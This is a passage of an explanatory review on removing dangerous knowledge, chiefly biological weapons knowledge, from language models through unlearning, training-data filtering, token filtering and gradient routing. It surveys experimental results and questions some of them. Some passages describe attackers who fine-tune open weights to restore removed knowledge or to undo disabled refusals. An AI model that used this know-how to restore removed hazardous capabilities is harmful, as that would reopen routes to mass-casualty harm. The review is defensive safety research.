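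To see what the directions represented, the researchers passed them through a model's final layer, which converts activations into scores for possible next words. Strong directions gave broad subject terms such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", and very common words such as "the" and "in". Weak directions gave nothing readable, so for each one the researchers ranked the forget sentences by how far they lay along it. The top sentences concerned narrow technical details. This is thin evidence that weak directions represent niche content, because the ranking included only forget sentences, most of which concern narrow details anyway.

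Their breakdown by strength, for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, is more informative. The last row follows by subtraction.

| Forget directions, strongest first | Share of forget variance | Share of retain variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| All others | 35.1% | 72.2% | 0.5 |

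These figures don't fit the 36.4%. The strongest 100 directions carry only 14.4% of the retain variance here, so the strongest 50 can't carry more than that. The 36.4% might be a share of the variance that the 400 analysed directions carry together. That calculation gives about 36% for Llama, but it gives about 41% for Qwen instead of the reported 30.5%, so it is unclear what the headline figures measure.

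The ratios are highest in the strongest directions, at 4.3 in Llama and 3.6 in Qwen, and fall to 1.4 and 1.3 in the weakest group. By this measure, the strongest directions are the most specific to dangerous text, which also seems to contradict the claim that strong directions are the shared ones. Part of the difference in ratios arises because the researchers ranked the directions by how much the forget set varied along them.

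Sondej and colleagues call the strong directions shared because harmless text also varies a lot along them. On average, the ten strongest directions each account for about 0.45% of the retain variance, compared with about 0.036% for each direction ranked 301–400. An edit of a given size therefore disturbs the model's processing of harmless text far more if it changes a strong direction. Each weaker direction is less useful for forgetting, but there are thousands of them, and those below the top 100 together account for more than half of the forget variance.

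That is a good account of where an edit does the least damage, but it doesn't establish the paper's further claim that the weak directions are specific to dangerous facts. Harmless text has about twice as large a share of its variance outside the top 400 directions as dangerous text does. In three other models, harmless text activated the weakest directions more strongly than dangerous text did. It is more accurate to say that harmless text activates each weak direction only a little.

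The analysis also helps explain why unlearning is easy to reverse. The researchers simulated an attacker who fine-tunes a model for 50 steps on the kind of text it was meant to forget. Within the analysed directions, the strongest 50 directions accounted for 34% of the resulting change, compared with 33–41% for existing unlearning methods. A developer who edits those directions damages neighbouring knowledge, and an attacker's training naturally changes the same directions again.

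### Free dimensions

Ronchetti measured how much of a layer harmless skills occupy, using 100 harmless questions and four open-weight models with 3 or 4 billion weights each. Each question had a dangerous counterpart on a similar subject. The measurements covered the attention part of each layer, which moves information between tokens. In the last quarter of the layers, 95% of the variance on the harmless questions fitted into about 8% of the dimensions on average. The other 92% seems to be available for changing the dangerous skill.

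The 8% comes from a favourable part of the network and a small sample. In the middle of the network, the share of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in harmless text rose from 4% with 10 questions to 16% with 100 and 26.6% with 500. It was still growing at 500, and real users ask about far more than 500 things. Capturing 99% of the variance with 500 questions took 59% of the dimensions. The share needed for 95% also varied widely between models, from about 2% in one layer of Gemma-3-4B to 40% in one layer of SmolLM3-3B.

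Even dimensions that harmless text never uses may be no help, because the dangerous skill may not use them either. Suppose, in two dimensions, that harmless text forms a line of points along the horizontal axis, and dangerous text forms a line tilted by 10°. Half of the dimensions are free, since harmless text never moves vertically. But the share of the dangerous variance in the vertical dimension is

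sin² 10° ≈ 0.03

so deleting it would leave 97% of the dangerous variance in place. If the dangerous line were vertical, the same deletion would remove all of it. The number of free dimensions is the same in both cases.

Variance is also an imperfect measure of importance. A detail that matters only in rare cases may add very little variance, so the 5% that Ronchetti left unprotected could include something a vaccine researcher needs. When edits confined to the free dimensions did substantially lower the hazardous exam score, the general exam score fell too.

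### Facts, skills and tendencies

How easily a developer can separate something from a model's useful skills may depend on whether it is a single fact, a skill that combines facts, or a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. Tendencies have so far been the easiest to separate.

The clearest example comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They collected harmful answers from models whose refusals they had disabled, and gave every weight a score:

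score = weight × gradient of the loss on harmful answers

A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make harmful answers less likely. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. Zeroing about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had already disabled refusals. Zeroing the same number of random weights of similar size did not have the same effect.

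Much of this mechanism served several kinds of harm. Weights that the researchers identified from malware requests alone also affected hate speech and instructions for physical harm. General test scores, including those for programming, mostly held up. But the same procedure could not separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities.

Safety training seems to create much of the separation. Safety-trained models showed a much better trade-off between removing dangerous skills and keeping useful ones than their pretrained versions did. Across checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers could impair harmful answers, beyond making the model refuse, only after the stage that trains it to prefer better answers over worse ones. Later checkpoints also had more total training, so this doesn't fully isolate the cause.

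The researchers had disabled the models' ability to produce harmful answers, but much of the underlying knowledge remained. The treated models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the answers, although some only looked like harmful advice and contained nothing usable.

Models probably have no single mechanism for all harm. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) compared the internal directions for harmful content and for unsafe use of software tools, and found a cosine similarity near zero through most layers of two models. Directions for the same risk, estimated from separate halves of the data, had similarities of 0.81 and 0.87, so noisy estimates can't explain the near-zero result. That result is compatible with the findings of Orgad and colleagues, who studied only written answers and looked at weights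 rather than directions.

In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) argue that models represent dangerous knowledge and toxic language differently, and that each needs its own unlearning method. When they first applied their method for dangerous knowledge to toxic language, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They then trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions these classifiers used differed between layers, with a similarity below 0.5 for most pairs of layers. A method that acted on a separate direction at each of nine layers reduced toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model.

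That is good evidence that toxicity needs different treatment, but only indirect evidence about dangerous knowledge. Atil and colleagues base the contrast between the two largely on earlier studies, which linked factual recall to particular words in a sentence and toxicity mostly to later layers. One of those studies also found that preference training leaves the components behind toxic language in place and teaches the model to bypass them.

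There is much less evidence about dangerous skills. WMDP questions mostly test facts, and the work on harmful answers tests whether a model will produce them. To help plan an attack, a model would need to know many facts, reason about them and comply with the request. Compliance is the easiest of these to remove, but removing it leaves the facts and reasoning available to anyone who can fine-tune the model.

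### Testing the comparison with chemistry

No published work appears to compare selective chemicals with selective removal in detail. Orgad and colleagues compare their experiments with studies of brain damage, in which an injury can destroy one ability and leave a related one intact. The chemical comparison is still useful because the successful drugs and herbicides met four conditions that researchers can look for in a model. The harmful organism differed in some way from the one to be spared, the harmful one depended on that difference, the spared one did not, and the harmful one could not easily get around the treatment.

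For dangerous knowledge, nobody has found a difference as clear as the bacterial cell wall. The variance ratios are more like trimethoprim, which binds an enzyme that humans and bacteria share. But the bacterial enzyme is tens of thousands of times more sensitive to the drug, while the ratios in *RepSelect* reach 4.3 for a group of directions and 21.5 for a single direction in another model. Sensitivity and variance are different, so the comparison only roughly indicates how much harder the problem is. The mechanism for producing harmful answers is a more promising difference. Training seems to have produced it, somewhat as Monsanto produced the difference between its soybeans and the weeds around them, though nobody designed it.

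A difference between dangerous and useful skills helps only if the harm depends on it. Woods showed this kind of dependence for sulfonamides when extra PABA cancelled the drug's effect. To test for it in a model, researchers have to disable a component and see whether the dangerous ability fails. Orgad and colleagues did this for harmful answers and showed that the weights they had found were necessary but not sufficient, since a model that kept only those weights stopped working altogether. Measurements of variance can't show this dependence, because a model may represent something in its activations without using it to produce an answer.

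Showing that useful skills do not depend on the same component is harder. Some antibiotics that target bacterial ribosomes can cause deafness because human mitochondria have similar ribosomes. Likewise, the models that Orgad and colleagues modified became worse at following instructions and refused more harmless questions about money. For facts, the example of Paris and Madrid suggests that a method will normally damage closely related facts unless it is designed to avoid this.

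An attacker with a model's weights can get around the removal of a skill by fine-tuning the model on text chosen for the purpose, which can take less than a day. Ryegrass needed years of selection before it could break down the herbicide diclofop. A model might also help cause the same harm in a different way. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model that has lost one chemical synthesis could propose another that uses different materials, and that entanglement makes such effects hard to predict.

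Collateral damage and easy recovery may have a common cause. In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that forgetting survived later fine-tuning if it occurred before the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, but was usually reversible if it occurred after that. They attribute this to damaging edits breaking general representations, which almost any text on the subject can repair. This fits the earlier finding that ordinary Wikipedia text restored much of the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models or methods.

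The most serious objection to the comparison with antibiotics is that a patient and a bacterium have separate cells and genes, so penicillin can destroy the bacterium without having to preserve any of its functions. A model's dangerous and useful skills are in one set of weights, and the developer wants to disable only the dangerous skill. This is more like disabling one chemical pathway in a cell without slowing the cell's growth, when many of the enzymes also serve other pathways. Pretraining puts little pressure on a model to keep skills apart, since learning one representation of viruses and using it for everything is more efficient than learning two.

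Some of the methods chemists use to kill weeds without harming crops have no direct equivalent for a finished model. Rice survives the herbicide propanil because it breaks the chemical down faster than weeds do, and sorghum seed can be treated with a protective safener that never reaches the weeds. But a permanent edit to weights that two skills share makes the same change for both. To treat the skills differently, a developer has to keep them apart during training or intervene only when a request concerns the dangerous subject.

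## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering removes text containing dangerous knowledge from the training data before pretraining starts, so the developer does not have to separate that knowledge from useful knowledge in the model afterwards. The developer still has to recognise dangerous knowledge, but it is easier to find in text than among billions of weights. Filters make mistakes, however, and a model can learn part of a missing subject from text about other subjects.

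### How a filter works

The developer starts by defining the subject, either in written rules or with examples. O'Brien and colleagues used the research papers behind WMDP's biology questions. People or a capable language model then label whether each text in a sample belongs to the subject.

The full training data may contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many to label with a capable model at a reasonable cost. The developer therefore trains a much smaller classifier to predict the labels and uses it to score every document. The developer then removes the documents that score above a chosen threshold, usually adds other text to replace them, and trains a model from random weights.

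A low threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones. A common compromise is the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Choosing a filter's threshold by F1 score gives equal weight to missing dangerous documents and removing harmless ones, which may be wrong for dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi found that the best threshold by F1 would have left 15% of medical documents in their training data, so they chose a stricter one that missed fewer of them but removed more harmless text.

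The threshold can change the amount of lost text severalfold. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in two stages, the second of which contained more scientific and instructional text. These are the shares of second-stage documents that three versions of their filter removed:

| Filter | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| Word list alone | 9.36% |
| Word list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | 4.96% |
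| Word list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.02% |

A threshold of 0.0105 means that the filter removed a document even if the classifier thought it only about 1% likely to be hazardous.

### Why a few missed documents matter

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much a model learns from the examples that remain. In one experiment they trained models on records of chess games and varied how many replies to check the models learned from. They then compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else. For this skill, a simple formula predicted the effect well:

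odds with filtering / odds without filtering = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

The odds are the probability of a legal escape from check divided by the probability of a move that leaves the king in danger. f is the fraction of examples that remain, and τ is how much the rest of the data teaches the skill, compared with what the skill's own examples teach. As the models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.014. Putting these values into the formula gives:

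| Examples remaining | Odds ratio in a weaker model | Odds ratio in a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.014 |

A filter that misses a tenth of the examples works nearly as well as a perfect one in the weaker model, but in the stronger model it leaves the odds eight times as high as a perfect filter would. The formula also worked for country capitals in a model with 7 billion weights, but other skills needed additional fitted constants, so these ratios may not apply to virology.

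A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. Rathi and Radford found that large enough models could still learn most of the retained subjects from the remaining text, though strict filters lowered performance on everything somewhat.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest published test of filtering documents about a dangerous subject out of training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their classifier read only the documents that a word list had flagged, so building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

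In each training stage, they tried the word list alone and the word list followed by the classifier. The hazardous score below comes from the WMDP biology test, given without the list of answer options. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Filter in first stage | Filter in second stage | Hazardous biology | General exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list | Word list | 24.4% | 43.2% |
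| Word list | Word list and classifier | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 25.2% | 43.2% |

All four filters brought the hazardous score close to the level of random guessing and lowered the general exam score by less than two points. The model in the third row scored higher on the general exam than the one in the fourth, even though its filter removed more text, so differences of about a point may be due to random variation.

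Filtering also made the knowledge harder to restore. In the 305-million-token test, the filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, did not raise their scores on hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good specialist text to be a greater obstacle, though it would be a small one in a widely published field such as virology.

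The researchers also tried adding false documents about the dangerous subject to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested filters to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The most accurate classifier was one of the company's large Claude models, given written instructions. It had an F1 score of 0.96 but was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

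They also tried having the large model check what the small one had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter, even though the extra check should have improved the filter. This is probably because the researchers had measured the classifiers' accuracy on documents written by a language model, which differ from real web pages. A high F1 score on artificial documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work.

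With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so

reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly, nor did scores for chemistry and biology, the subjects that suffered most when the filter was too strict. Chen and colleagues compared several thresholds and reported this one as a good trade-off, so the result may somewhat overstate how well filtering works. The unfiltered model also knew little about the dangerous subject, and filtering left two-thirds of that knowledge in place. Chen and colleagues did not test how quickly fine-tuning would restore the third that was removed.

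### Filtering single tokens

An otherwise harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, but a document filter has to keep or drop the whole document. Models can learn a good deal from small fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in their experiment on medicine and biology.

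Labelling every word by hand would have been impractical, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They selected about 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any active medical feature, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Finally, they trained a classifier with 224 million weights to imitate these labels. The classifier read the text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

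The researchers tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. In masking, the model still reads a medical token as context for later words but isn't trained to predict it. In replacement, the model isn't trained to predict the token either, and a blank marker takes its place, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences readable but lets the model form some representation of the medical words. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

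The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The comparison of token and document filtering used additional models with 521 million weights, trained with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filters raised the loss on biology papers as well as on medical ones, so neither method affected only medicine. But at the same loss on medicine, token filtering always gave a lower loss on biology.

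In the largest models, both kinds of filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to about chance. Scores on the retained subjects stayed about the same, except for a slight drop in biology after token filtering. On common health questions from the public, the token-filtered models answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their answers to ordinary, non-medical requests were about as good as the unfiltered model's.

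Only replacement made refusal training more effective. The model trained with replacement refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary requests no more often. The model trained with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Document filtering worked badly because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

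Rathi and Radford think refusal was easy to learn because the model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar. A developer might therefore struggle to make such a model refuse one removed subject and discuss another.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

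Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold slowdown for medicine when they replaced medical tokens in the training data of their largest model. Filtering out whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the token-filtered model knew about as much medicine as an ordinary model trained with roughly one seven-thousandth of the computation.

The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the data. Larger models in the series also received proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size, and the largest model used an estimated 900 times as much as the smallest. A model trained with 7,000 times less computation than the largest would have only about 20 million weights, well below the smallest model in the series. The general result doesn't depend on the exact number, since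 the slowdown grew steadily with model size and token filtering beat document filtering at every size.

The figure also doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text and compared how many tokens each needed to catch up with the unfiltered model. The model with token replacement needed 13 times as many as one treated with RMU, the one with masking three times as many, and the one with document filtering only one and a half times as many. Marosi and Antal put the text needed to undo the filtering at less than 0.2% of the original training tokens, a share that fell as the models grew.

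Filtering thus held larger models further back, but they needed a smaller share of their training data to catch up. Drawing on their chess models, Marosi and Antal explain that the better a model gets at everything else, the less it has left to learn. Some of their models trained only on games without checks. When these models first saw a check, the legal reply they ranked highest was the move actually played in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on everything. They had learned to judge moves from other positions. A similar model, which had read replies to check but never trained on predicting them, still gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. It mainly lacked the rule that a player must respond to check, which it learned quickly once the researchers supplied the examples.

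They found the same pattern with a realistic subject. A model with 7 billion weights was trained with only 3% of the usual text on Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When the researchers continued its training on unfiltered data, it closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Before this extra training, 18% of its Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After extra training equal to 13% of the original amount, 37% compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

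This budget is much larger than the one in the test by O'Brien and colleagues, which used about 0.055% of the original amount, so the two results are compatible. Filtering remained better than unlearning in the chess experiments, where models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned and then lost it.

### Knowledge and tendencies

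Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies, the reverse of what researchers found when they looked for separate mechanisms in trained models. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to make models less harmful by filtering unsafe text and rewriting some of it in a safer form. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of one of these filtered models and found that these versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

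O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for detailed scientific facts than for harmful behaviours because the facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results so far. *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

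### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Some developers of specialised biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2, which models DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely affected its predictions for other proteins. No such comparison exists for Evo 2, because nobody has trained an unfiltered version.

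Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filtered models were worse at several tasks involving viral proteins, and the difference grew with model size. Going from the smallest to the largest model improved predictions of viral mutations only about 36% as much with filtering as without it, compared with 99% for non-viral proteins. The 36% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%.

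This is good selectivity by the standards of language models, perhaps because databases label proteins by the organism they come from, so the filter can use those labels instead of classifying text by topic. But people who design vaccines or track new variants also lose help with predicting viral mutations. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored most of the lost performance at a modest cost. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering should be combined with controls on access to the models or the data.

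### What developers say they filter

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered out some harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear data when training the two open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of the same models, adds that OpenAI reused filters from its earlier GPT-4o model and cut several biology datasets by about half. Shrinking a whole dataset presumably removes ordinary biology along with hazardous biology.

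OpenAI has published less about its newer models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety" and mentions screening for illegal content, but names no filter for weapons knowledge. The description of training data in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only one specific aim, reducing personal information. OpenAI may still filter for weapons knowledge without having said so. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another developer's model, states that its developers removed personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but have yet to add the filters they plan for individual harms.

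The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists data filtering among the safeguards that appear in some but not all of its members' safety frameworks. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Stella Biderman, who worked on that study, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune magazine's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), and attributed this to competition and concern about copyright. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the filters in commercial models are as selective as those in published experiments.

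### The costs to developers and defenders

Running a filter takes little compute, but good labels are harder to get. Rathi and Radford used labelling models far more capable than the ones they were training, which the developer of the world's most capable model could not do. When they flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. However, token classifiers, unlike document classifiers, learned to outperform the weaker classifiers that had supplied their labels.

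Retraining is the larger expense. A filter affects only models trained after it is built, so a developer who discovers a new hazard in a finished model has to pretrain a new version or use one of the less durable methods that edit the weights.

Correcting a filter that removed too much is easier. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing the filtered model to the public and, for trusted users, training a copy on the text the filter removed. This would cost much less than pretraining twice. It relies on the same fast relearning that helps attackers, though attackers first have to collect the text.

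Without such a copy, defenders lose the same knowledge as attackers. The evidence that this loss can be kept small comes mostly from medicine and biology, where much of the useful text is about something other than the removed subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists separating offensive from defensive cybersecurity as an unsolved problem for filtering. Masking individual tokens would not help if defenders need the same sentences that make a report on a software flaw dangerous.

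## Training dangerous knowledge into parts that can be deleted

Filtering the training data discards some harmless text along with the dangerous text, and the model still learns from any dangerous text the filter misses. Gradient routing keeps all the text but controls which weights it changes. Text on the dangerous subject mostly changes a small set of weights reserved for that subject, and the developer deletes those weights after training. This is meant to keep the dangerous knowledge separate from the rest, which ordinary training does not do.

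### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. Gradient routing adds a mask, a number that depends on both the text and the weight. In simplified form:

change in weight = −learning rate × mask × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each step. A weight with a mask of 1 learns as usual, and a weight with a mask of 0 doesn't change. The model still predicts with all its weights, so it can use its general knowledge of grammar and chemistry to predict a sentence about viruses, while only the reserved weights learn from that sentence.

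An early experiment suggested that when a few examples are routed to one part of a model, related knowledge can end up there too. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights. They reserved one number, among the activations passed between its layers, for predicting the token "California". After training, the tokens most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed none of these. Raising the number made the model write about California.

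Expand, route and ablate is a three-step method for removing a capability. In an experiment with a small model trained on children's stories, the first step added new units to some layers. During training, the second step lowered the learning rate of the original weights in those layers for selected tokens in stories that mentioned forests or trees, so that the new units did most of the learning. The third step deleted the new units and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

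When the researchers labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering out the labelled ones did. The advantage remained after they fine-tuned both models on 64 forest stories. When they labelled every forest story, the filtered model resisted fine-tuning best. Gradient routing also raised the loss on the stories it was meant to spare, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

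They then tried virology in a model with 700 million weights, routing only 20 tokens such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved units was not selective by itself, since it raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on general web text. After a short repair on general text and some retraining on two virology documents, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement hardly changed the virology figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But the comparison probably makes the removal look more selective than it was, because the retraining used only two virology documents while the repair used more varied text.

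### Selective gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradient as it passed backwards through the activations. This disrupts training by changing what earlier layers learn, since their gradients pass through the same activations. It also lets the forbidden text update some of the weights that carry a layer's result to the next one. Shilov and colleagues fixed both problems with selective gradient masking, which calculates every gradient normally and then zeroes the gradients for weights that the text must not change.

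In their Wikipedia model with 254 million weights, they reserved a small part of every layer for biology. It consisted of 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units and one of the 32 attention heads. Three rules governed training:

| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as not biology | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
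| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for non-biology text trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them later harms it less. Shilov and colleagues applied the rule to a random tenth of the non-biology articles and treated the rest as unlabelled. After training, they deleted the reserved weights by setting them to zero.

They compared the result with their weak filter, which removed only biology, and their strict filter, which also removed neighbouring subjects. The table shows compute ratios, where 1 matches an ordinary model.

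| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to be removed) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Culture, geography and history | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.95 |

The filtered models score above 1 on general subjects because they had the same amount of training, with less biology and more of everything else. Selective gradient masking loses the equivalent of about 5% of the training compute on general subjects, or 6% by another figure in the same paper. The 0.01 for biology is less certain than the other figures because it lies slightly beyond the range of the models that Shilov and colleagues used to convert loss into compute.

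As Shilov and colleagues emphasise, their model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model at any given loss on the close neighbours. But this compares models at different points in training. After training, the model with selective gradient masking performed about as well on medicine, chemistry and environmental science as an ordinary model with 62% of the training, while the weakly filtered model matched one with 93%. A developer with medical customers and a fixed budget might well prefer the weak filter, which removed most of the biology. The researchers reply that larger models could learn much more from the few biology passages a filter misses, so filtering may work less well on those models than it did here.

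The deletion was hard to reverse. In the relearning test, their model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to match an ordinary model's loss on biology, as many as the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model needed 325 and the RMU model only 50. Their model relearned faster at first than a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general subjects, so the researchers think the deletion may have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

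The method could also separate military topics from the closely related subjects of history, biography and transport. When the researchers removed military topics instead of biology, they found a similar pattern.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a related method for isolating passages that a model memorises because they recur in its training data. The paper reports doing this in models with about a billion weights while preserving general language skills. For biology, Shilov and colleagues tested a close equivalent that still let forbidden text update the attention heads and some of the feed-forward weights. It did less damage to other subjects than selective gradient masking, but for the same amount of damage it removed less biology than masking or either filter did.

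### Absorption and leakage

The main argument for routing labelled dangerous text instead of deleting it is that routing can also deal with dangerous text that nobody has labelled. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In their explanation, the reserved weights first learn some features of the subject from the labelled text. Those features then help predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which lowers the error. With less error left to correct, the other weights learn less from that text.

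A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a correct prediction needs a contribution of 1 from the general and reserved weights together, and labelled text has already taught the reserved weights to contribute 0.9. An unlabelled text then leaves an error of only 0.1. If both sets of weights learn at the same rate, each corrects half of the error:

general weights = 0.1 / 2 = 0.05

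reserved weights = 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95

After the developer deletes the reserved weights, only the general weights' contribution of 0.05 is left. A filtered model has no reserved weights, so its general weights would eventually learn the full contribution of 1 from the same text.

Absorption requires the reserved weights to take part in predicting the unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, gives each subject its own module and uses only that module for text with the subject's label. In the experiment with forest stories, it sent unlabelled forest stories to the general module, which learned about forests in full. If any forest stories were unlabelled, replacing the forest module with the general one made the model better at forest stories. Selective gradient masking has the same weakness if someone wrongly labels dangerous text as safe, because the reserved weights are then switched off.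 The developer should therefore leave doubtful text unlabelled.

Shilov and colleagues' experiment with English and Spanish stories shows how well absorption can work. They left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, and the final model learned only as much from those 144 million tokens as it would have from 965,000 in ordinary training, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter has a leakage of 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from any text that gets through. In the largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, which is encouraging because it suggests that leakage falls as models grow, although even the largest model tested was tiny by current standards.

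Routing kept leakage low but weakened the model's English. With only 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model four-fifths of the way through training. Routing had its clearest advantage when the classifier caught 40–80% of the Spanish, and no clear advantage when it caught all of it.

The researchers also looked for absorption in the gradients. As expected, unlabelled Spanish produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English did. But the gradients in the general weights were about the same size for both languages, which seems hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, but did not test this.

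In the language experiment, the researchers chose the unlabelled stories at random, so they closely resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss text that looks unusual, such as a dangerous detail in an article about something else. The reserved weights may help less in predicting such text, and the general weights would then learn more from it. The Wikipedia experiment is more reassuring on this point, because its labelling errors came from a real classifier.

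### GRAM

Roland and colleagues extended routing to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. They added a small feed-forward module for each subject to every layer of an ordinary model. With four subjects, the output of that part of a layer is:

output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + m₃ · module₃(x) + m₄ · module₄(x)

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is the ordinary feed-forward part, which is always on.

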